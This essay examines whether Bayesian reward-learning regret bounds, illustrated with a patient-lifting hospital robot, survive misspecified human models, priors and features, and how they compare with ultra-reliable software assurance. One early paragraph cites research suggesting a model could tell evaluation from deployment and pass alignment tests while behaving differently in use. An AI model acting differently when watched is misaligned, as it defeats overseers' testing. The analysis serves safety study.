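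The rationality assumption is at least as important. A robot that has the right reward but plans badly will answer every preference question correctly and may still drop a patient. This is a realistic problem because reinforcement learning rarely finds an exactly optimal policy in a large task. Unlike a preference test, which checks only the robot's goals, a regret bound also covers its mistakes in pursuing them, if someone can measure the policy's feature counts. Action questions test the policy itself, but only in the states they cover.

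Later work has often used other approaches. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) reviews alignment verification but checks its own robots in other ways. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) lists "unit tests" for rewards and policies as a research goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) replaces the single true reward with a population of requirements and examines whether one system meets new requirements drawn from it. Its guarantees cover only the population as the designer represents it, which may not capture what people want.

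Every test that relies on the robot's answers also assumes that the robot answers truthfully and would act the same way outside the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that evaluation prompts can be told apart from deployment prompts by the internal activations of all six models studied, so a model could in principle pass an alignment test and still behave differently in use.

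## Do the bounds hold when the model of the human is wrong?

Most bounds computed from a reward posterior assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a value of β that the designer picks. Real people are not Boltzmann-rational, and no designer knows the right β, so whether the bounds can be trusted depends on how wrong the model can be before they fail.

### One misstep

Suppose that in the simplified tile-crossing task, the robot initially gives probabilities of 0.774, 0.121 and 0.105 to red-tile costs of 1, 3 and 20. It then sees the demonstrator step on a red tile when a white one would have been just as convenient. If a red tile costs c, the misstep loses c − 1 points, and the Boltzmann model gives it a probability of

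1 / (1 + exp(β(c − 1)))

Suppose the demonstrator's true β is 0.1 and their penalty for a red tile is 20. They then make this mistake 13% of the time, but a designer who assumes that β is 0.2 would predict only 2%.

| Cost of a red tile | Before the misstep | After it, β = 0.1 | After it, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.884 |
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
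| Shortcut's value-at-risk at 0.99 | 36 | 36 | 2 |

Doubling β lowers the bound on the shortcut's regret from 36 to 2, and the computation shows no sign of an error. The sampler draws correctly from the posterior it was given, and drawing more samples still gives a bound of 2. CVaR at 0.99 falls less, from 36 to 19.8, because it still includes the reward under which the shortcut has high regret. But a second misstep would lower it to 2.8.

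### Why more data may not help

With a correct model, more demonstrations would eventually correct a bad start. With a wrong one, they can make matters worse. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the process that produced the data. For choices between a few actions, this divergence is

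Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the real probability of each action and q is the probability under the hypothesis. It is zero when the two agree.

Suppose that the true penalty for stepping on a red tile is 20 and β is 0.1, but the designer assumes that β is 0.5. When a red tile and a white tile are equally convenient, the demonstrator steps on the red one 13% of the time.

| Cost of a red tile | Missteps predicted with β = 0.5 | Divergence from the real choices |
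|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.307 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.057 |
| 20 | 0.007% | 0.849 |

The true cost fits worst, because a demonstrator with a β of 0.5 would almost never make a 19-point mistake. On average, each choice multiplies the odds of a cost of 3 over a cost of 20 by about 2.2. After 20 choices, even starting odds would typically grow to about 8 million to 1. At any α in normal use, the robot would then report that the shortcut's regret is at most 2, when it is 36.

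A posterior can be centred in the right place and still be too narrow. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, study the normal distribution that a posterior approaches as data accumulate. They derive from it that Bayesian credible sets, which contain a chosen share of the posterior, are not valid confidence sets if the model is wrong. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) describes a case where the posterior closes in on the true parameter, but its credible sets need not match confidence sets even with unlimited data.

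Counting the same evidence more than once makes the bounds hold less often than their stated confidence level. Suppose a nurse makes one decision, to pass the bed on the left, and the robot records it as four independent choices. If it counts every decision four times, a normal posterior will have half the standard deviation it should. Its 0.95 quantile will then lie above the true value in only about 79% of repetitions, and its 0.99 quantile in about 88%.

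These theorems need conditions that reward learning often violates. According to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), Kleijn and van der Vaart's concrete conditions for independent data include a non-singular Fisher information, which roughly means that the data contain some information about every parameter. Demonstrations contain no information about the penalty for a hazard that never came up, so the posterior over that penalty stays where the prior put it instead of concentrating.

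A wrong prior therefore does permanent harm where the demonstrations provide no evidence about the reward. In the tile task, the cost of 20 has a posterior probability of 0.03, and it affects the value-at-risk at 0.99 only if that probability exceeds 0.01. A designer whose prior odds for that cost were a little under a third as high would get a bound of 2 instead of 36. Only evidence about red tiles could correct this, however many other demonstrations the robot saw.

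### Tests with random mistakes

Brown and Niekum tested the effect of a wrong β. On 200 random grids, their simulated demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time. For β from just above 1 to 10, the value-at-risk bound at α = 0.95 was highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound. At β = 50, the value-at-risk bound often fell below the true regret.

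Earlier papers had used values of β between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, so a designer who took β from the literature could easily have picked one that fails here. The bound also tightened as β rose. A user can see that a bound is tight but not that it is wrong, so tuning β until the bounds look useful would push it higher, toward values where the bounds fail.

No value of β describes this demonstrator exactly. With four actions, one of them best, the demonstrator takes each wrong action 5% of the time, however bad it is. The Boltzmann model matches that rate only if β times the loss from a wrong action is 2.83, so the loss would have to be 0.28 for β = 10 and 0.057 for β = 50. The bounds held despite this mismatch at the lower values of β, which is encouraging. But a low β also keeps the posterior close to the prior, and the prior was right in this experiment because Brown and Niekum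 drew the true rewards from it.

Trinh and colleagues ran a small experiment on how noisy demonstrations affect their stopping rule. The robot stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Identification accuracy stayed above 95% until more than about 30% were suboptimal. The number of demonstrations the robot asked for showed no clear trend and stayed within about 6% at every noise level, so the robot did not respond to worse demonstrations by asking for more.

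Participants in the user study chose suboptimal actions less than 15% of the time, which is within the safe range. However, both noise experiments used random mistakes, whereas people's mistakes follow patterns.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Random mistakes partly cancel out over many observations because each is as likely to err in one direction as another. But a bias errs in the same direction every time, and each repetition updates the posterior as if it were new evidence.

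A demonstrator who plans only four steps ahead starts three steps from a reward of 1 and eight steps, in the other direction, from a reward of 3. The demonstrator doesn't see the larger reward and goes to the nearer one. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards are worth 0.73 and 1.29 at the start. A robot that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10 gives this choice a probability of 0.4% if the far reward is worth 3 and 99.4% if it is worth 0.5. Two such demonstrations move the odds by a factor of about 76,000 towards the wrong value of 0.5, although the choices contain no information about the far reward.

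*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar gridworld example of a short-sighted person. It also compares reward inference that used the correct model of each simulated irrationality with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. In random decision problems and a driving task, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than differences between the irrationalities did. When the robot knew the type of irrationality, it sometimes learned more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

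### Can behaviour reveal both the goal and the bias?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people's biases and rewards cannot both be learned from the same demonstrations without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) is the policy that the person follows.

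Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Some of the alternatives are less contrived. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p by

−p(R) = p(−R)

The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) then predict the same behaviour. A nurse who skilfully avoids hurting patients acts like one who wants to hurt them but always chooses the action least likely to do so. A learner can reduce the ordinary ambiguity of demonstrations by watching the same person in new environments. This ambiguity is worse because the two pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment, so more environments would not separate them.

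The consequence for regret is severe. For any policy π, adding its regrets under R and −R gives

(Vmax(R) − V(π, R)) + (Vmax(−R) + V(π, R)) = Vmax(R) + Vmax(−R)

The right-hand side is the difference between the best and worst returns under R, which is the largest regret any policy could have. At least one of the two regrets must be at least half this maximum. So a worst-case bound that allows for every planner can never guarantee that a policy's regret is less than half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

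Scientists usually choose between hypotheses that fit equally well by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and argue that some of the simplest compatible pairs are useless:

- The reward is zero everywhere and the planner always outputs the person's policy. A robot with this reward could do anything and have no regret.
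- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner maximises immediate reward. A robot with this reward would copy the person's mistakes.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner minimises immediate reward. A robot that maximised this reward would avoid doing anything the person does.

The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and one could invent a language that favours the right answer. It also doesn't rule out reward learning. Nobody thinks the perfectly incompetent nurse exists, and a prior that excludes such people restores useful bounds. But excluding them relies on a belief from outside the demonstrations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The Boltzmann model is a strong normative assumption.

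### Which errors does the Boltzmann model tolerate?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in the model of the human leave the conclusions intact when the learner has unlimited data. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator is not robust to any such error. The Boltzmann model is much more robust, because it recovers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often.

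Brown and Niekum's noisy demonstrator fits that description. But computing a regret bound also requires knowing how bad the other actions are, and the Boltzmann model gets this wrong. Since the noisy demonstrator takes each wrong action 5% of the time, a learner that can assign any reward to any action would infer that every mistake loses the same amount, 2.83/β. Bumping the bed rail would look as bad as dropping the patient. If the learner has to rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best one, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β.

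That exception seems to contradict the tile examples, in which a wrong β was dangerous. The results differ partly because the theorem assumes unlimited data, and partly because the learner in the theorem can rescale the reward to make up for the wrong β, whereas performance bounds fix the scale so that regret is meaningful.

Suppose a white tile has a penalty of 1, a red tile has a penalty of 1.5 and the true β is 1, but the designer assumes 0.25. To match the demonstrator's choices between the two colours, the learner must infer a difference in penalty of 2 instead of 0.5. If it can rescale both penalties, it can fit the data with 4 and 6, which keep the true ratio and rank the routes correctly. If the white tile's penalty is fixed at 1, the red tile's must be 3. The inferred penalties would then imply with high confidence that the detour has no regret, although the shortcut is really better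 by 1 point. So a low β isn't always cautious. It widens the posterior when data are scarce, but with plenty of data it exaggerates the strength of the demonstrator's preferences.

Errors about how people discount the future, or what they expect to happen in it, are harder to tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies identically) to 1 (they are opposites). If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor for the demonstrator, or slightly wrong transition probabilities, the distance between the learned and true rewards can reach 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so the learner is unlikely to assume exactly the right discount factor.

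Potential shaping explains why a tiny error in the discount factor can matter so much. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is undetectable at any size, but only when the discount factor is γ. If the discount factor is 0.01 lower, the term includes an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′) for entering state s′. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, this is an incentive of 10 points that the demonstrator never had.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small changes in the observed behaviour itself. Under the Boltzmann model, two nearly identical policies can lead to opposite inferred rewards. For example, someone who very slightly prefers red and someone who very slightly prefers white both act almost at random, but their rewards are opposite.

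These results are worst cases over nearly unrestricted rewards. A reward with eight weights of limited size, one for each kind of terrain, may be unable to represent a shaping term of 1,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but only if the restricted set still contains the true reward.

### Does a better model give a better reward?

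Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they too start with a worst case. They study the single most likely reward instead of a posterior. When actions are continuous, they can construct a demonstrator who is as close as they like to the assumed model but leads the learner to reward parameters whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in this way, because the construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data set.

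Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ, with curvature of at least some constant k. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/k) × average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour

so improving the model of the person lowers the limit on the error. They also bound the divergence for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ, it is at most

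2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this comes to 7.3. If the reward weights have length 1, their squared error can't exceed 4, so the guarantee is uninformative unless k is more than about 3.6.

A small error in the discount factor does limited harm in Hong and colleagues' analysis but unlimited harm in Skalse and Abate's theorem, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best. They also assume that the log-probability is strongly concave in θ, which fails whenever the data don't constrain some direction in θ, because the log-probability is flat in that direction. Hong and colleagues' guarantee therefore excludes the ambiguity that makes performance bounds necessary. Skalse and Abate object that most real cases don't have a single best-fitting reward,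 that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong concavity usually holds, and that two rewards a small distance apart can rank policies in opposite orders.

The experiments are still informative about ordinary biases. In three gridworlds, Hong and colleagues simulated people who undervalued the future or overestimated their control over a slippery environment. In Lunar Lander, they simulated people who misjudged the lander's power or were still learning. The learned reward improved steadily as the assumed model approached the simulated person's behaviour. They then collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. Mixing more of this human behaviour into the learner's model again reduced the error.

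In each of these tasks the learner had to infer one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. The results suggest that small modelling errors usually cause small errors in the best estimate. They don't show whether a 0.99 quantile still covers the truth. In the tile task, a small shift in the posterior was enough to make that coverage fail.

Theoretical results on Bayesian inference in general are just as mixed. Hong and colleagues cite a proof by Owhadi and colleagues that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and a proof by Sprungk that inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

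### Features and options the robot doesn't know about

A model of the person includes what they notice and what they could have done. Suppose the red tiles in the demonstrations are always wet, and the nurse avoids them only because of the water. The demonstrations show very precisely that a wet red tile has a total weight of −2. If the robot has one feature for redness and another for wetness, and the weight of each has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its posterior for the redness weight has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The central 95% of this posterior, from −2.4 to 0.4, includes the true weight of 0.

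If the robot has no feature for wetness, it assigns the whole −2 to redness with near certainty. On a new ward where the white tiles are wet and the red ones dry, it would confidently carry patients across the wet floor. With a wetness feature, the robot still couldn't tell which explanation is right, but its posterior would be wide enough to include the right one. A spurious feature such as redness is therefore most dangerous when the feature it stands in for is missing.

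The robot can also be wrong about the person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this error, which can be catastrophic. In the tile task, suppose that a trolley blocks the detour and the demonstrator has to take the shortcut. A robot that doesn't know about the trolley treats the shortcut as a free choice. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is 88% if red tiles cost 1 and about 2 in 10¹⁶ if they cost 20. After this single observation, the posterior gives almost no probability to a cost of 20, and the shortcut's value-at-risk at 0.95 falls from 2 to 0.

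If the trolley blocks the shortcut instead, the robot wrongly concludes that red tiles are probably worse than it thought. It then takes the detour more often, which does little harm on this floor.

### Learning β and mixing models

If β is unknown, the robot can infer it together with the reward. Suppose the robot in the first example gives equal prior probability to β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. After the misstep, it assigns a probability of 0.016 to a red-tile penalty of 20, compared with 0.00002 if it had assumed β = 0.5. The shortcut's value-at-risk at 0.99 is again 36.

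Mixing works because the probability of a dangerous reward is an average over the models m:

P(danger | D) = Σ P(m | D) × P(danger | D, m)

If the right model keeps half the weight and gives the danger a probability of 0.03, the mixture gives the danger a probability of at least 0.015. The same formula applies to mixtures of biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann review, inferred people's preferences together with specific biases of this kind. Adding every conceivable planner to the mixture would also add the perfectly incompetent nurse again, so someone has to choose which planners to include. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

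Inferring β also has limits. Choices between white and red tiles determine only the product β(c − 1). If 13% of choices are missteps, a cost of 20 with β = 0.1 fits as well as a cost of 3 with β = 0.95, however many choices the robot sees. Brown and Niekum point to a method by Zheng, Liu and Ni that learns β from many demonstrations of differing quality, but they leave open whether it would work with a few demonstrations of similar quality.

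Trinh and colleagues suggest calibrating β before the demonstrations begin. For example, the robot could watch the person make 100 choices in a game where one option is known to be worth 10 points more. Someone with a β of 0.1 would choose wrongly about 27 times, and a 95% interval for β would run from about 0.06 to 0.15. This interval would exclude 0.2, the value that hid the danger in the first example. The method assumes, though, that the person is as careful in the game as on the ward.

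### Checking the fit

A designer can also check whether the fitted model predicts what people do. With an assumed β of 0.5 and possible costs of 1, 3 and 20, the posterior concentrated on 3, which predicts about 27 missteps in 100 choices. The real demonstrator makes about 13, more than three standard deviations below the prediction, so this check would reveal the mismatch.

But if the robot can consider any cost, it will settle on 4.8, which is wrong even though it predicts exactly 13 missteps. The shortcut's regret then appears to be 5.6 instead of 36. A more flexible reward can hide an error in the model of the person, and testing predictions on held-out demonstrations wouldn't expose it. Good predictions are necessary for trusting a bound but don't show that it is right. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) study the related problem of measuring when a robot's whole space of hypotheses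 is wrong, for demonstrations and physical corrections.

### Robust likelihoods

A robust likelihood limits how much the robot learns from each observation. One version raises the likelihood to a power below 1, which gives a generalised posterior. If the robot has counted every decision four times, a power of ¼ restores the posterior's correct width. Unlike lowering β, this leaves the best-fitting reward unchanged, so it can't correct a posterior that is centred on the wrong reward.

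Another version assumes the person sometimes acts at random. Suppose the robot allows a 20% chance of this when it sees the demonstrator take the shortcut because of the trolley. That choice then has a probability of at least 10% under any reward, and a red-tile penalty of 20 keeps a posterior probability of 0.004 instead of almost zero. This is enough to affect the value-at-risk at 0.999 but not at 0.99. If the trolley is there ten mornings in a row, that posterior probability falls to about 3 in 100 billion, so this likelihood protects better against an isolated surprise than against a persistent bias.

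### Calibrating on people with known rewards

The most direct check is to run the whole procedure on people whose rewards the designer knows. This is feasible for simple tasks, since Trinh and colleagues gave their participants the reward weights for the grid. For each person, the designer subtracts the bound from the robot's true regret, so the difference is positive if the bound was too low. With 99 people, the designer adds the 95th smallest difference to every later bound. If every ordering of these 99 people and the next person is equally likely, the corrected bound holds for the next person with probability at least 95%.

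This argument doesn't depend on a model of how people choose, so it covers short-sightedness, wrong values of β and missing features, as long as they occur among the people tested. It requires at least 19 people for 95% confidence and at least 99 people for 99%. With 11 participants, Trinh and colleagues could support a confidence level of 11/12, or about 92%.

People who resemble the real demonstrators are hard to find. Someone who follows assigned weights in a grid may make different mistakes from a nurse at the end of a night shift. The guarantee is also an average over people. If one nurse in 200 has a bias that hides a serious danger, there is a 61% chance that none of the 99 has it.

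## What can such a bound certify in a safety-critical deployment?

Before a hospital lets a robot lift patients, it needs to know how often the robot is likely to hurt someone. At α = 0.99, a bound of z computed from a reward posterior supports a narrower claim that, given the demonstrations, there is at least a 99% probability that the policy's expected return is within z of the best possible return under the demonstrator's reward. That claim depends on six premises.

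| Premise | What has to be true | How it could fail in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The designer's model gives the right probabilities for what each action leads to | The robot's grip slips more on wet skin than the model predicts |
| Features | The features include everything the demonstrator cares about | There is no feature for the patient's pain |
| Prior | Every serious possibility starts with a realistic probability | Rewards under which a fall outweighs everything else start close to zero |
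| Human model | The demonstrator chooses actions as the likelihood assumes, with the assumed β | A tired nurse keeps making the same mistake |
| Sampler | There are enough independent samples, drawn after the designer froze the policy | The random walk never reaches the rewards that make a fall very costly |
| Operating conditions | The robot works with the patients, equipment and starting positions that the designer assumed | The hospital buys higher beds |

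*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explicitly states two of these premises, that the learner knows everything about the task except the reward and that it knows β. The experimenters could make both true in the paper's gridworlds.

Neither α nor δ covers the chance that a premise is false. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe how engineers can include that chance by estimating the probability that their assumptions hold and, to be conservative, counting every case in which an assumption fails as a system failure. If the hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that all six premises hold, a bound at α = 0.99 supports a probability of only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Raising α to 0.9999 brings this to just under 90%. The designer would then do better to check the premises, for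 instance by running the whole procedure on people whose rewards are known, than to compute a more extreme quantile.

### The case for using a bound

A bound needs only a few demonstrations and applies to any policy. Brown argues that the alternative is to give a robot many demonstrations and hope that it learns a good policy.

Trinh and colleagues add that people often can't tell from a robot's policy or learned reward whether it matches what they want, so they shouldn't have to guess when the robot has had enough training. With a bound, the robot can judge when to ask for more demonstrations and when to keep using an older policy that is safe but slow. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* points out that ordinary demonstrations may rarely include risky situations, even though people most want reliable behaviour there. A learner that computes its own risk can ask about these situations.

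These arguments are strongest if the bound can stop a deployment but never approve one by itself. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 candidate policies are dangerous, and ordinary trials catch 90 of them, so 10 would reach the ward. If the hospital adds the bound to the trials and it catches half of those 10, only 5 reach the ward. But if the hospital replaces the trials with the bound, and it catches half of the 100 dangerous policies, 50 reach the ward.

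### Safe by whose standards?

A regret bound compares the robot's performance with the best possible performance at what the demonstrator was trying to do. When the demonstrator is a nurse, the bound protects the patient from the nurse's clumsiness but not from bad priorities. If the nurse cares more about finishing quickly than about the patient's comfort, the best policy under the nurse's reward is to rush, and a robot with zero regret will rush too. More demonstrations from the same nurse would only increase confidence in the inferred reward. The designer could use demonstrations from several nurses or ask patients to compare recordings, but someone still has to decide whose preferences count.

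Even with the right priorities, a policy with zero regret can still cause accidents. If every way of lifting a certain patient carries a 1% risk of a fall, the best policy has no regret but still drops that patient about once in 100 lifts. Brown also notes that a robot that knew the demonstrator's reward perfectly would still find it difficult to learn a policy safely. A bound on the finished policy doesn't cover injuries that happen while the robot is learning.

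Matching human performance can still be a worthwhile standard where people often fail. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk because human surgeons make many mistakes. A hospital could make a similar argument for a robot that lifts patients, but it would have to compare how often the robot and the nurses drop patients, and a regret bound gives neither rate.

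### Can low regret hide a rare disaster?

Expected return adds up everything the reward counts, so a policy can make up for occasional disasters by doing slightly better the rest of the time. Suppose a policy loses 1,000 points for dropping a patient, and everything else about a lift is worth between 0 and 10. A fast policy that earns 10 points per lift but drops one patient in 100 has an average return of 0, the same as a slow policy that earns nothing and drops nobody.

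We can work out how much protection a regret bound gives in this example. Write U for the average value of everything except falls, and p for the probability of a fall. For the evaluation policy and the best policy (marked with a star),

regret = (U* − U) + 1,000 × (p − p*)

Since U can exceed U* by at most 10, a regret of at most 0.1 guarantees only that

p − p* ≤ (0.1 + 10) / 1,000 = 1.01%

Even a bound of 0.1 points allows about one more fall per 100 lifts than under the best policy. For this argument to limit the excess to one per billion lifts, the penalty for a fall would have to be about 10 billion points.

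One reply is that a reward with the right weights already accounts for this trade-off. If a fall is only 100 times as bad as the difference between the best and worst ordinary lift, the fast policy is as good as the slow one. A hospital that rejects this should either raise the penalty for a fall or separately limit the probability of falls. The limit is easier to check, because the hospital can count falls without knowing anyone's reward function.

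Value-at-risk can also miss disasters, because it ignores the size of losses beyond the quantile. Brown's remedy, CVaR, only helps if the samples include the reward under which the policy is disastrous. Suppose a reward with a posterior probability of one in a million gives the policy a regret of 10,000. It should add 0.2 points to the policy's CVaR at α = 0.95, since 10,000 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.05 = 0.2. However, an estimate from 2,000 independent samples has a 99.8% chance of leaving that reward out. If the reward appears once in the samples, the estimate rises by about 100 points.

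Brown warns that concentrating entirely on the tail can produce absurdly cautious behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. A lifting robot could similarly avoid every fall by leaving patients in bed, which would also harm them.

### From one in a hundred to one in a billion

Safety engineers often ask for much smaller probabilities than the 1% or 5% that a reward-posterior bound leaves uncovered. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft and 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor in urban trains. Even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

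To see what it would take to compute a bound at a similar level, we can use the minimum number of samples from the order-statistic argument. For α = 1 − 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.05,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10⁹

With fewer than about 3 billion independent samples, even the largest sampled regret would not be a valid bound at 95% confidence. ValueWalk needed 0.77 seconds per effective sample on a grid of 144 cells, so 3 billion would take about 73 years on one computer, or about a month on 1,000 computers running in parallel.

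The prior is a bigger obstacle than computing time, because it largely determines what lies in such a remote tail. With Brown and Niekum's uniform prior over eight weights, the probability that a single feature has more than a share x of the total weight is 8(1 − x)⁷ for any x of at least one half, which reaches one in a billion at x = 0.962. If the demonstrations contained no evidence about such rewards, a bound at the 1 − 10⁻⁹ quantile could exclude those in which avoiding a fall matters more than 25 times as much as everything else in the task combined, though few hospitals would consider them that improbable.

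A prior that looks more natural can be just as arbitrary. A normal distribution assigns a probability of about one in a billion to values more than six standard deviations above the mean. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a similar bell curve with heavier tails, assigns about one in 1,100 to values that far out on the same scale. The two probabilities differ by a factor of almost a million, but if the demonstrations never involve the hazard, we can't tell from them which distribution is right.

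Littlewood and Strigini found the same dependence on the prior when they studied testing. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and its unknown failure rate has a gamma prior with parameters a and b. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

( (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t) )ᵃ

With a prior chosen to represent complete ignorance, the probability that a program runs for another t hours without failure, after t₀ failure-free hours of testing, is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and an even chance of lasting a billion would require a billion hours of testing. The alternative is to start with a strong belief. If a = 1, a tester who wants an even chance of a million more hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must have believed before the test that the program had an even chance of lasting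 999,000.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did the calculation without a prior. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission, the expected time until one unit fails is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units at once reduces this to 114 years. A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take longer.

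Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system in which, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. If a robot asked for a new demonstration after every accident, patients would suffer those accidents and the improvements could diminish in a similar way.

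Simulation can shorten testing for slow tasks. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input per hour would need only 31.7 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Running the tests on 1,000 computers would reduce that to about 12 days. They exclude such slow systems from their argument because engineers don't usually classify them as real-time systems. A lifting robot might be testable this way if it did one lift per hour and a simulator could run each lift in a tenth of a second.

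But someone has to decide whether each of those 10 billion simulated lifts was acceptable. A program can count falls, but it can't score a lift by the nurse's standards, because the robot is still trying to infer them. A person who judged each lift in 10 seconds would need about 3,200 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also point out that once testing is fast, confidence depends more on whether the simulator and the program that checks its results are correct.

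Not every system has to meet the standard for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini say in the same article that they never proposed a universal numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A bound at α = 0.9999 needs about 30,000 independent samples, which is feasible. But the uniform prior over eight weights would still assign a total probability of only about one in 10,000 to rewards in which one feature carries more than 80% of the weight.

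Standards for conventional software have also had to work around these limits. Littlewood and Strigini quote airliner certification guidance that set no numerical requirement for software errors because no available method could produce sufficiently trustworthy numbers. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating the most critical software. The standard also recognises that such testing can't easily demonstrate extremely high reliability.

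### Why isn't 99% a failure rate?

An α of 0.99 means that the policy's regret is at most z under 99% of the posterior over rewards. If the true reward is in the other 1%, regret may exceed z throughout the robot's time on the ward. The bound therefore does not guarantee that the robot will fail in at most 1% of its lifts or hours.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals buy robots with the same policy, trained on the same demonstrations. If each robot independently had a 1% chance of being dangerous, about 10 would be dangerous. If instead there is a 1% chance that the policy is dangerous because its inferred reward is wrong, there is a 99% chance that none of the robots is dangerous and a 1% chance that all of them are. The expected number of dangerous robots is the same in both cases, but in the second, if one hospital's robot is dangerous, no other hospital has a safer one to learn from.

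Littlewood and Strigini separate a claim about a system from the confidence in that claim. "Fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour" is a claim, and 99% could be the confidence in it. On this view, it is a mistake to compare a 1% posterior probability with a required rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because the probability expresses confidence and the rate is part of the claim.

However, this distinction doesn't make the remaining 1% harmless. Suppose that a robot would seriously injure someone 10⁻⁹ times per hour if the inferred reward is right and 10⁻³ times if it is wrong. Averaged over the 1% doubt, the rate is

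0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is 10,000 times the required rate. Nearly all the expected harm comes from the possibility that the claim is false. To bring that part of the average below 10⁻⁹, the hospital would have to reduce its doubt to less than one in a million.

Supervised operation can reduce some of this doubt. A robot that injures people 10⁻³ times per hour has only an e⁻¹⁰ chance of going 10,000 hours without an injury. After that many injury-free hours, the probability that the reward is wrong falls from 1% to about one in 2 million, and the average rate falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But this calculation assumes that the only possible rates are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³. If there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate was 10⁻⁵, 10,000 hours without an injury would hardly reduce that chance. It alone would add about 9 × 10⁻⁹ injuries per hour to the average,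 so the hospital would again be relying on its prior.

Setting a low standard at first may therefore be the honest choice. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that people can sometimes accept less stringent requirements early in a system's working life, provided they treat this as a decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the technical evidence. For example, a hospital might begin with a nurse holding a stop button, and patients would need to know that the robot was still on trial.

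### How do other kinds of assurance compare?

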